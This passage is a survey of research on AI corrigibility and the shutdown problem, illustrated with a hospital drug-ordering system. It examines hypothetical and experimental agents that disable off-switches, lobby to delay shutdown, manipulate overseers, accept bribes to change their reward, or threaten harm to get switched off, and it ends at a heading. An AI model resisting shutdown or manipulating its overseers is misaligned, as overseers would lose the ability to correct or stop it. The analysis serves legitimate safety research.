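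Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave a more hopeful account in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He thought an agent that tries to do what its overseer wants would be corrigible as a result, since overseers generally want to stay informed, stay in control and fix their mistakes. The agent only has to be roughly corrigible at the start, because it will then recognise that the overseer would like it to be more so, and will help her find its remaining faults. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", by analogy with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside the rim.

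How reassuring this is depends on how flawed an agent can be and still start inside the bowl. Suppose the ordering system is wrong about how often the pharmacist wants reports, but right that she wants to know about its errors. It will tell her its reporting schedule, and she can change it. But if it wrongly believes she doesn't want to know about its errors, it won't report that mistake or any other. The most serious faults are therefore in the part of the agent that is supposed to help with correction, and an agent with a bad enough fault there starts outside the bowl. Christiano's argument doesn't show whether training can reliably put a system inside the bowl, which is an empirical question.

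### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. He set out the idea in a series of posts that opens with *0. CAST*, short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target". He notes there that the work is his own and that other MIRI researchers may not endorse it. His agent would see itself as a flawed tool and focus on giving its operator the power to fix its flaws. It would order medicines because the pharmacist had asked for them, and it wouldn't value full shelves for their own sake.

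A fixed penalty for tampering can become too weak as jobs get larger. Harms's proposal addresses this problem by designing an agent that places no independent value on the job, so there is no such value to grow until it outweighs the operator's control. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to mix corrigibility with other final goals. He also thinks the parts of corrigibility depend on one another, so training an agent to have them one at a time might be like building an animal organ by organ and expecting it to live.

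Harms gives two reasons for thinking that corrigibility is easier to instil than good values. First, it is a much simpler concept than human values, which makes it a larger target for training. Second, he accepts a version of Christiano's basin of attraction, in which a mostly corrigible agent lets its operators correct its remaining flaws, while an agent with slightly wrong values will usually protect those values. He needs the second reason because he expects current methods to miss the target at first. He proposes a long period of experiments in which researchers look for lapses in unfamiliar situations and train against them, but says a lot of risk would remain.

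A concept that is simple for people to describe may not be simple for a training process to pick out, and there is very little evidence on this. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published by Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea in practice. He has since tried to fund some. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that his Corrigibility Research Fund awarded $27,000 in prizes in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in all. He gave $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a method of turning a goal into one that accepts updates, which he called perhaps the clearest advance. But he didn't consider any of the past year's publications a huge leap in understanding.

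A more political objection is that an agent with no values of its own serves whoever controls it. Harms concedes that misuse is probably the greatest flaw of his approach. If the operator ordered a biological weapon, his agent would check several times that the operator understood the consequences and then build it.

He replies first that most people who use an AI system aren't its operators, and a corrigible agent will refuse dangerous requests from the public if its developer tells it to. His second reply is that mistakes are a greater danger than misuse. He argues that people broadly understand how to keep a powerful tool in responsible hands, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system with the right values on the first attempt.

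The reply about users doesn't help if the operator is the one who wants the weapon. Harms would rely on good institutions to prevent that, but this seems like a lot of reliance when the technology might let a few people act without anyone else's cooperation. But a system that follows its own values brings back the original problem if it also refuses correction. As a compromise, the system could decline to make the weapon but not resist when the operator shuts it down or retrains it. This protection is limited, since a determined operator could retrain the system to remove the refusal. Retraining would at least take time and require the help of people who know how to do it, any of whom might object.

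### Hard cases

**The operator dies.** No one has pressed a button or made a request, so Thornley's and Thorstad's conditions only require the ordering system to carry on competently, and it could go on ordering drugs for years. Harms originally wanted the agent to write a note saying it no longer had an operator, finish any order it was already carrying out, and shut down. It would do the same if the operator had been missing for a long time without explanation. If the operator had appointed a successor, it would answer to that person instead.

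In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, a post dated 22 November that he says he wrote quickly, Harms (2026) changes his answer. His best guess is now that the agent should become passive. It would stop acting on the outside world, much as if it had shut down, but would continue to observe and think. If the agent is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily if it can still listen. He thinks the same question arises when an agent is first switched on and the agent concludes that its makers have left an essential part of corrigibility undefined.

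It is harder to check that a passive system is only listening than to check that a computer is off, and the passive system has to decide for itself what counts as acting on the world. Harms's reason for keeping the agent running is also instrumental, since running helps it remain correctable. That reasoning may be sound when the operator has disappeared, but if a living operator told the agent to shut down, the same reasoning would give it an excuse to refuse that sounded corrigible.

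Suppose a pharmacist misreads an order for 500 tablets as 5,000 and reaches for the button to stop the system. The four requirements allow the system to point out the correct figure, because a plain true statement is neither deception nor manipulation, but they don't allow it to lock the button while it explains. If she presses the button anyway, the system should stop, and she can read the explanation in the log. Thornley's conditions are stricter on a literal reading, since a system that speaks up to keep her from pressing the button is trying to prevent the press.

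An unnecessary shutdown might lose the hospital a day's orders, and it could do much more harm if the system were controlling an infusion pump. Letting the system override stops that it is confident are mistaken would prevent some of these losses, but it would also defeat the stops meant to catch the system's own faults. A system with a fault in its arithmetic would be just as confident that the pharmacist had misread the figure. For equipment like the pump, it is safer to decide in advance what stopping involves, such as handing over to a nurse, than to let the machine judge whether a stop is justified.

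**True information would change the operator's mind.** A system can't avoid influencing a pharmacist who has the power to switch it off, because both its reports and its silence affect her decision. It couldn't obey a ban on all influence, so definitions of corrigibility have to refer to what the system is trying to do. Suppose it fills its monthly report with 29 good orders and mentions one missed recall in a footnote. If it arranged the report this way to avoid being switched off, it has manipulated her, even though every sentence is true. It hasn't manipulated her if it puts first what she would most want to know, even if that leads her to keep it running.

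Researchers could test for this by comparing the reports a system writes when it believes the button is connected with those it writes when it believes the button is disconnected. A consistent difference would suggest that the prospect of shutdown was affecting the reports. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a system that recognised the test could write the same report both times.

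**The order comes from someone without authority.** The system receives an email in the pharmacist's name, from an address it has never seen, telling it to stop ordering. If it always obeys such messages, anyone with an email account can leave the hospital short of insulin. If it ignores them, it may ignore a real order that she sent from home. The 2015 requirements refer to "programmers" without explaining how an agent should recognise them. Thornley's button avoids this problem, or shifts it to whoever guards the room where the button is kept, but Thorstad's more general "request" raises it again.

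In most jobs, a system that doubts whether a stop order is genuine can reasonably pause and check with the pharmacist through a channel she is known to use, because a pause usually does less harm than a faulty system that keeps running. An order that weakens her control, such as one to disconnect the button, should need much stronger proof. But a system with a reason to keep running could find something suspicious about every stop order. Engineers can reduce this risk by taking the decision away from the system, with a key-operated switch or a command that separate software verifies.

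### Developers' written rules

AI companies have had to take positions on some of these questions in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude not to undermine its principals' ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. Claude's principals are Anthropic and the businesses and users whose instructions it acts on. Anthropic also asked Claude to give this kind of safety priority over its wider ethical judgement during the current period of AI development, because training might have left Claude with mistaken values that neither it nor Anthropic had noticed.

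The constitution allowed Claude to disagree openly and to decline a task as a conscientious objector, but not to use deception, sabotage, escape or resistance to shutdown to get its way. Anthropic had therefore chosen a middle course between Harms's agent, which would build the weapon, and one that defends its values against correction. If Claude had strong evidence that legitimate authority over it had been lost, for example because someone had stolen Claude, it was to withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist being shut down or retrained. Harms reached a similar answer for the case of the dead operator.

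The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the model from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals in themselves. This rule alone wouldn't cover the systems that Omohundro and Thornley worry about, which keep themselves running in order to finish a job. Such a system would normally break another of OpenAI's rules, which requires the model to follow instructions in order of their authority, but only if someone had told it to stop.

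The Model Spec had a more specific rule for models that work on their own for long periods. The model and the people it worked for had to agree on the scope of the work, including a "shutdown timer", a time or condition at which the model had to stop acting. It then also had to halt any sub-agents and any processes still running. A hospital that used this rule could stop the insulin deliveries without first finding the program on the rented server, provided the ordering system kept track of what it had started.

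## Preferences designed to leave the off-switch alone

A shutdown timer restrains a system that may still gain from running longer. Soares and colleagues wanted to remove that gain. They compared penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking its shutdown button to putting a refrigerating element next to the heating coil of a toaster that burns bread. An agent with such penalties keeps searching for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

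### Compensation for a shutdown

The earliest design of this kind is utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person in a room with a detonator, ready to set off explosives and destroy the AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that wanted to survive would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it had no reason to do so.

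The 2015 version uses one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another for shutdown, U_S. Suppose that in the 100-step example, U_S gives the agent 10 units for shutting down properly after a press. If the designers simply switch from one function to the other when someone presses the button, the agent still expects 55 units if it leaves the button alone and 95 if it gives up 5 to disable it.

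A larger reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. If U_S gave 200 units, the agent would do better after a press than without one, and would give up some reward to cause one. A reward of exactly 100, the value of a full run, makes the agent indifferent between them, but only until the value of its normal work changes. If that value unexpectedly rose to 150, the agent would again have an incentive to prevent a press.

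The agent therefore has to recalculate the balance itself. For each action a that it could take before the operator decides, it works out a correction term:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

If the operator presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a). The first part of f adds the utility the agent would expect from continuing its work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown.

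| Action | Total if nobody presses | Total if someone presses | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 10 + (100 − 10) = 100 | 100 |
| Pay 5 to disable it | 95 | 10 + (95 − 10) = 95 | 95 |

The agent now neither gains nor loses anything if the button is pressed, so it won't give up 5 units, or even a hundredth of a unit, to prevent a press. It still shuts down when the button is pressed, because f is fixed by then and the agent can only improve its score on U_S. Soares and colleagues proved that, until the press, the agent acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser of U_N that is certain nobody will press the button.

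### The switch it won't repair

That certainty is also the design's main weakness. Suppose the agent runs part of its work on a second server, and the cable that carries the stop signal there breaks. Repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 1 unit. The designers anticipated such failures, so U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown that leaves the second server running.

| Action | Total if nobody presses | Total if someone presses | Expected total |
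|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the cable | 99 | 10 + (99 − 10) = 99 | 99 |
| Leave it broken | 100 | −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 | 100 |

The agent saves its unit and leaves the cable broken. A penalty of a million would make no difference, because the correction term fully offsets it. For the same reason, the agent won't make any effort to ensure that the programs it writes obey a stop signal. The 2015 version therefore misses one of the aims that Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists for the method, that the AI should want to keep its switch. Soares and colleagues doubted that they could easily fix this, since the offset is central to how the method works. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" wouldn't help either, because it might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

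Another failure is called managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the correction term makes the case with a press worth 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 either way, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

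An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its operators would press the button. If operators tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency. Soares and colleagues suggested that this might be solved by having the agent estimate what it would have earned if the coin had landed the same way but nobody had pressed the button. They left the details to later work.

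### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claimed that his design meets all the demands of the 2015 shutdown problem, including the one about successors. He tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides to stop petrol cars and presses a button, and the agent then loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use its remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

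Without a correction term, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. If each effort delayed the press by two steps, the press never came. Holtman also tried adjusting the reward for electric cars after the press. When each effort could move the press by 0.6 steps, the agent lobbied for a later press at a reward of 1.5, for an earlier one at 2.5, and not at all at exactly 2. At every level of lobbying power he reports for his own correction term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars.

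Holtman thought the agent failed to protect its shutdown behaviour partly because of how Soares and colleagues modelled it. Their utility function exists outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, so no agent would have a reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world, where the agent or something else could change it. His agent judges its future self by the reward function it has now. Roughly, the correction deducts the reward an agent would earn after the off-switch is pressed if it faithfully followed the shutdown function. A future self with a corrupted shutdown function would earn less than the deduction, which the present agent counts as a loss.

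In one simulation, the agent could change its reward for petrol cars after the button press. It was indifferent to raising the reward from −2 to 0.5, because it would still have built electric cars, but it would not raise it to 1 or more.

This protects the reward function but doesn't by itself protect the button. Holtman also gave the agent an action that disabled the button. The agent left the button alone if the action reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, and was indifferent if the action had no effect. If the action raised production by 1 per cent, the agent either disabled the button or pressed it itself. Holtman concluded that engineers must make sure tampering always uses up resources, which he thought was usually not very difficult. This seems harder to ensure for an agent that works through software, where switching off a monitoring process may free computing power.

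Holtman also found that the agent could be bribed to remove its own correction term. In the simulation, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offered it extra petrol cars for doing so. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it accepted only offers of more than 5,000 cars. But Holtman warned that an agent with a very large penalty might divert resources into protecting itself from giant meteorites, and would give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

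A commenter on *New paper corrigibility with utility preservation*, Holtman's announcement on the Alignment Forum, doubted that corrections of this kind would scale to everything people want from corrigibility. Few others engaged with the proof, and forum users came to call it "Holtman's neglected result". Holtman later wrote that he couldn't fully blame people for neglecting it, as the paper was "full of a lot of dense math".

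### Preferences within one length

Thornley's theorems suggest that a useful agent will seldom be neutral about when it shuts down, but they assume that its preferences are complete. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to drop that assumption. He would train agents to meet a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown. The condition has two parts:

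1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of histories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it has no preference between them if it would choose at random.

The fact-finding agent shows how this differs from ordinary neutrality. With complete preferences, it could be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, but under POST it is neutral about all 36. It always chooses a short run with 4 facts over a short run with 3, yet it chooses at random between either of them and a long run with any number of facts. No utility function can describe this, since two short runs with different utilities can't both have the same utility as one long run. Thornley says people have such gaps in their preferences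 too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

A human's gap closes if the difference between the options becomes large enough. Thornley admits, for example, that he would choose pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. His agent's gap never closes, so the agent chooses at random no matter how many facts a long run offers.

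Thornley describes POST as a third line of defence, after trying to make agents do what people want and trying to make them averse to resisting shutdown. Those first two targets depend on complicated human preferences. For example, whether an agent has kept itself running by satisfying its user or by manipulating them depends partly on what the user would approve of. The length of a run, by contrast, is a number that the training program can read. POST also doesn't require the agent to have good goals. Thornley argues that even an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would allow shutdown, provided it prefers more paperclips only when comparing histories of the same length.

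### From random choice to paying nothing

An agent that chooses at random between being shut down and running on doesn't sound safe. Thornley's argument needs a further step, because an agent's actions in the real world seldom settle how long it will run and usually just change the odds. He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. Take two options, X and Y, that leave the same run lengths possible. The agent chooses X over Y if

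Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u(X | l) is the utility of X given that the run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so changing them earns the agent nothing.

In the 100-step example, a short run is worth 10 units and a long run 100. Suppose the agent can give up 5 units to lower the chance of the off-switch being pressed from 50 to 1 per cent.

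| Option | Short run | Long run | Sum | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 110 | 55 |
| Pay 5 to make a press unlikely | 5 | 95 | 100 | 94.1 |

Unlike the ordinary maximiser, Thornley's agent doesn't make this trade, but it can still plan ahead. If it could spend 2 units on a tool that added 20 to a long run, its sum would rise to 8 + 118 = 126, and it would buy the tool. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person might save for old age but would see no reason to wear a seat belt.

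The agent has no more reason to repair its switch than the utility-indifferent agent had, though Thornley's conditions never required repair. If repairing the cable loses the agent 1 unit in a run of either length and otherwise changes only the odds of a shutdown, the sum falls from 110 to 108.

Critics of incomplete preferences say that agents with such preferences can be exploited. The fact-finding agent might trade a long run with 3 facts for a short run, and then the short run for a long run with 2 facts, having no preference in either trade but ending up worse off. An agent that noticed this danger might fill in its missing preferences as a precaution and so lose its neutrality. Thornley answers that it could instead avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on options it no longer has. He replies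 that designers need only know whether an agent can behave this way. His reply seems fair as a defence of whether such behaviour is possible, but the plan is another behaviour that training must instil and that must last.

### A reward for varied choices

To train such an agent, researchers have to reward random choice, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do. When an agent can always tell what state it is in, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy. Thornley and his co-authors address this by repeating the task many times, reducing the reward for run lengths the agent has chosen often, and preventing it from remembering its earlier choices.

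They measure the result with two scores. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the run lengths the agent chooses:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Here P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. Usefulness is the share of the best possible result that the agent achieves, given the length it has chosen:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

C is the value of the coins the agent collects, with later coins discounted. In these test worlds, the agent can choose a long run over a short one by pressing a button that delays shutdown. Suppose it can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 4 in a long one, ignoring the discount.

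| Agent, collecting all it can | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses | 0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Presses 90 per cent of the time | 0.47 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Presses half the time | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The training reward, called DReST, is meant to produce the last of these agents. The agent repeats one task in a series of short episodes. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

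λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes 1 coin out of 1 count as much as 4 out of 4. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. In the fifth episode, collecting everything earns 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 in a long run and 0.9^(1 − 2) = 1.11 in a short one. An agent with a memory would simply alternate. Without one, it does best by choosing each length with equal probability, and Thornley and his co-authors proved in earlier work that every optimal policy for this reward has the maximum Neutrality and Usefulness.

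### Gridworlds and a language model

That earlier work tested the reward only on simple agents in a single gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), asked whether the behaviour would carry over to tasks the agents hadn't seen. They note that most proposals for shutdownable agents haven't been tested experimentally. Besides their own method, they list safe interruptibility and a method by Rubi Hudson, whose work Harms's fund rewarded. Hudson trains agents to act as if they could reject a shutdown request without losing anything, but to accept it once it comes.

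Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds of up to five by five cells. They trained each network for 100 million steps, in series of 32 episodes, then tested it on 200 gridworlds with new designs. For comparison, they trained "default" agents rewarded only for the value of the coins. The scores are averages over five training runs.

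| Agent | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were also more useful than the default ones, which surprised the researchers. The default agents had done better in training but lost more of their skill in the new gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising their training tasks, though they didn't test this.

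They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on 400 written versions of the task. Each prompt described a coin within reach, a more valuable coin reachable only by pressing the delay button, and five courses of action. In 1,000 test prompts with higher coin values, the default model pressed the button and took the better coin every time. The DReST model did so 436 times and took the nearer coin without pressing the button 564 times. Both scored 1.000 for Usefulness. The DReST model's Neutrality averaged 0.966 per prompt, so it chose nearly at random whether to press the button on each prompt, rather than consistently pressing it on some prompts and leaving it alone on others.

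A final test comes closest to the shutdown problem. In each of 100 prompts, the model could either influence a human overseer, which gave a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, or keep the oversight, which gave a higher reward for any given run length. The default model influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent.

That is a large reduction, but an assistant that manipulates its overseer in nearly half of all cases is far from safe. This rate is also about what one would expect if the model had learned to choose at random between options that affect how long it runs. An agent that followed Neutrality+ should have kept the oversight every time, since that option was better at every length. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents that satisfy POST go on to follow Neutrality+. Until that is shown, the argument that training for random choice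 produces a system that leaves its off-switch alone is incomplete. The language model was also choosing from a list of options about an imaginary gridworld, and its choices did not affect its own shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the method gives up too much performance. He compares a neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off keeping his tax money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent collects as much as it can for any given run length, but ignores that it could make the run longer.

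With 1 coin in a short run and 4 in a long one, the agent gives up 1.5 coins on average, or 37.5 per cent of the 4 it could have had. If the long run offered 400 coins, the agent would still press the button half the time and give up 199.5 on average. Thorstad points out that the loss in coins has no upper limit. He calls such losses a "safety tax", which may be worth accepting for a necessary protection. But he doubts that developers should accept it here before anyone has shown that agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters.

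Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of Usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and that average coins would be closer to it. They rejected average coins because an agent could score well only by always choosing the longer run, and an agent with that preference is liable to resist shutdown. For usefulness in the ordinary sense, they rely on Thornley's argument that an agent following Neutrality+ would behave much like an ordinary maximiser that can't affect when it is shut down. They haven't yet tested this.

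Thorstad is right about the gridworlds, where the agent chooses how long it runs and nobody minds if it runs longer. An agent would lose less performance in a job where people decide how long it runs. A hospital's ordering system doesn't need to affect its own running time to order medicines well, and the tool-buying example suggests that Neutrality+ would let it prepare for a long run. But some jobs require a system to keep itself running. A delivery robot that was neutral about running out of power would make no effort to reach its charger, unless its designers defined shutdown to exclude a flat battery. How much performance developers would lose therefore depends on how often they could avoid making the agent responsible for keeping itself running.

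### Five objectives in order of rank

Utility indifference and POST both leave an agent with no reason to look after its switch. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the switch a separate score that outranks the agent's task. He starts with a proof that a single reward can't do the job. He considers a class of problems with three features:

- The agent can shut itself off, which gives a reward of 0 for ever after.
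- It can tamper with its reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice as high as any it could otherwise earn.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

He proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted total reward meet all five requirements of the 2015 shutdown problem across this class. Suppose the agent receives at most 1 per step, and each later step counts for 0.9 times the previous one. Normal work is then worth up to 10 in total, and shutting down is worth 0. If tampering raises the reward to 2.1 per step, it is worth about 19. The agent would rather tamper than work, and would rather stay in a catastrophic state than shut down.

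The theorem is narrower than the phrase "no single reward" might suggest, because it rules out only the simplest design and not every agent with a single goal. It fixes the reward for being off at 0, which excludes the compensation that utility indifference would provide, and it assumes that every agent has a way to seize its own reward.

Nayebi's alternative has five scores, in order of rank:

1. Deference: the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts.
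2. Switch access: it doesn't change the chance that the off-switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells the person is true.
4. Low impact: it avoids actions that permanently remove future options.
5. The task itself, with a limit B on how high or low the score can go.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10, and any irreversible side effect lowers the fourth score by at least half a point. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A lie lowers the third score from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted sum by 2 × 42 = 84. By lying, the agent could gain at most 41 from the fourth score and 20 from the task, so it tells the truth.

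The limit on the task score addresses the problem of the aversion becoming too weak as jobs get larger. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round model where the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch working. He extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, where it becomes an upper limit on the probability of failure.

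His design also limits performance, because an agent that always defers can't do anything until someone approves it. In the hospital, a pharmacist would have to check every order. The one-round version fails the repair test too, because the second score penalises any change, up or down, in the chance that the switch will work. An agent that mended a cut cable would therefore lose points.

A real system would have to learn these scores from data and would get them slightly wrong. In the one-round model, Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by C × ε, where C depends on the gaps between the weights and ε combines the planner's shortfall with four times the largest error in the total score. For the weights above, C is about 3. An error of 0.01 in the deference score shifts the total by 0.73, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Wider gaps between the weights would help, but the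 learned scores would still have to be very accurate in every situation the agent could meet. Nayebi acknowledges that his method moves the difficulty to the quality of the data and the evaluation, which he considers an ordinary machine-learning problem. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

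### Agents that want to be switched off

A more radical approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed in 2016 how this could work for an ideal agent. It gets a negative reward in every state except being off, where the reward is 0, so it shuts down at the first opportunity. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent "fairly safe" but not very useful, since it shuts down before doing any work.

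An agent whose goal is to be shut down is useful only if its operators control the switch and let it earn its shutdown by working. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends a design of this kind. Its main attraction is that if the agent escaped its operators' control and got hold of its own off-button, it would press it, whereas an ordinary agent that escaped could go on pursuing its goal. The paper calls this a "tripwire", because the unexpected shutdown would also warn people that the system had become capable enough to escape.

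Soares and colleagues warned that the agent might misbehave to get itself switched off. Suppose it loses 1 unit for every step it runs, and the operators will switch it off when it finishes a 100-step job. It would lose 100 units by finishing the job, but only 5 if it frightened the operators into switching it off after 5 steps, for example by threatening to poison a patient. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious.

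If an agent wants to be shut down, its operators could try to discourage threats by never shutting it down in response. They might instead pause it, correct it and make it start the job again. But they would then be refusing to use the off-switch just when the agent was behaving dangerously, and an agent that doubted their resolve might still make threats. If the agent could shut itself down, it would have no reason to threaten anyone, but it would also have no reason to do the job.

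In 2022, David Dalrymple proposed a less drastic variant: giving the agent a utility function that covers only a limited period. An ordering system whose utility function covered the hospital's shelves only until midnight on Friday would have no reason to keep itself running on Saturday, though it could still have a reason to prevent a shutdown on Wednesday.

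## Deferring to a human who may know better

The designs above mostly take an agent's goal as given and adjust what the agent gains or loses from a shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the agent uncertain about its goal. The agent tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what she values. This gives it a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because her decision whether to press it is evidence of what the agent should do.

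### Act, switch off or wait

Suppose the hospital's ordering system is considering replacing a drug with a cheaper equivalent. U is the value of this change to the pharmacist, and it is negative if she would be worse off. The system has three options:

- It can make the change without asking her, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the system thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
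- It can propose the change and wait. She then either allows it or switches the system off. If she always decides correctly, this is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0.

If the system thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the system waits.

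Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the human always decides correctly. In that case, waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

The proof depends on the system treating the button press as evidence about U. If the system thought the pharmacist pressed the button at random, it would never strictly prefer to wait. For example, if she stopped it half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the system would do better to switch itself off. Thorstad cites this approach to support his point that a shutdown request changes an agent's beliefs.

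### A human who makes mistakes

Let e be the probability that the pharmacist decides wrongly, by blocking a good change or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off if e is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so the system would still ask her even if she were wrong two times in five. But the limit falls quickly as the system becomes more confident that the change is good.

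| Probability that U is +10 (otherwise −20) | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | The system waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10e | No such value |

The system defers as long as it expects to learn something useful from the pharmacist. If it is already certain, it gains nothing by asking even a perfect pharmacist, and does worse by asking one who sometimes makes mistakes. Its confidence also affects what it does instead of asking. In the first row, it switches itself off if she is too unreliable, which is a safe way to fail. In the other rows, it makes the change without her.

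Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to a human. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off-switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler can't judge whether it is driving properly.

In their own model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gains the following by waiting:

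Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance that she approves rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random.

A machine that is too uncertain about what people want is less useful to them, because it discounts good evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. The loss from excess uncertainty was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

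*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the machine estimates the human's utilities from her signals. If her rationality is limited, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities. A learning method that produces only a single best guess is therefore a poor choice. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, since the system in the second row of the table is uncertain and still bypasses a pharmacist who errs one time in five.

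### Too cautious or too permissive

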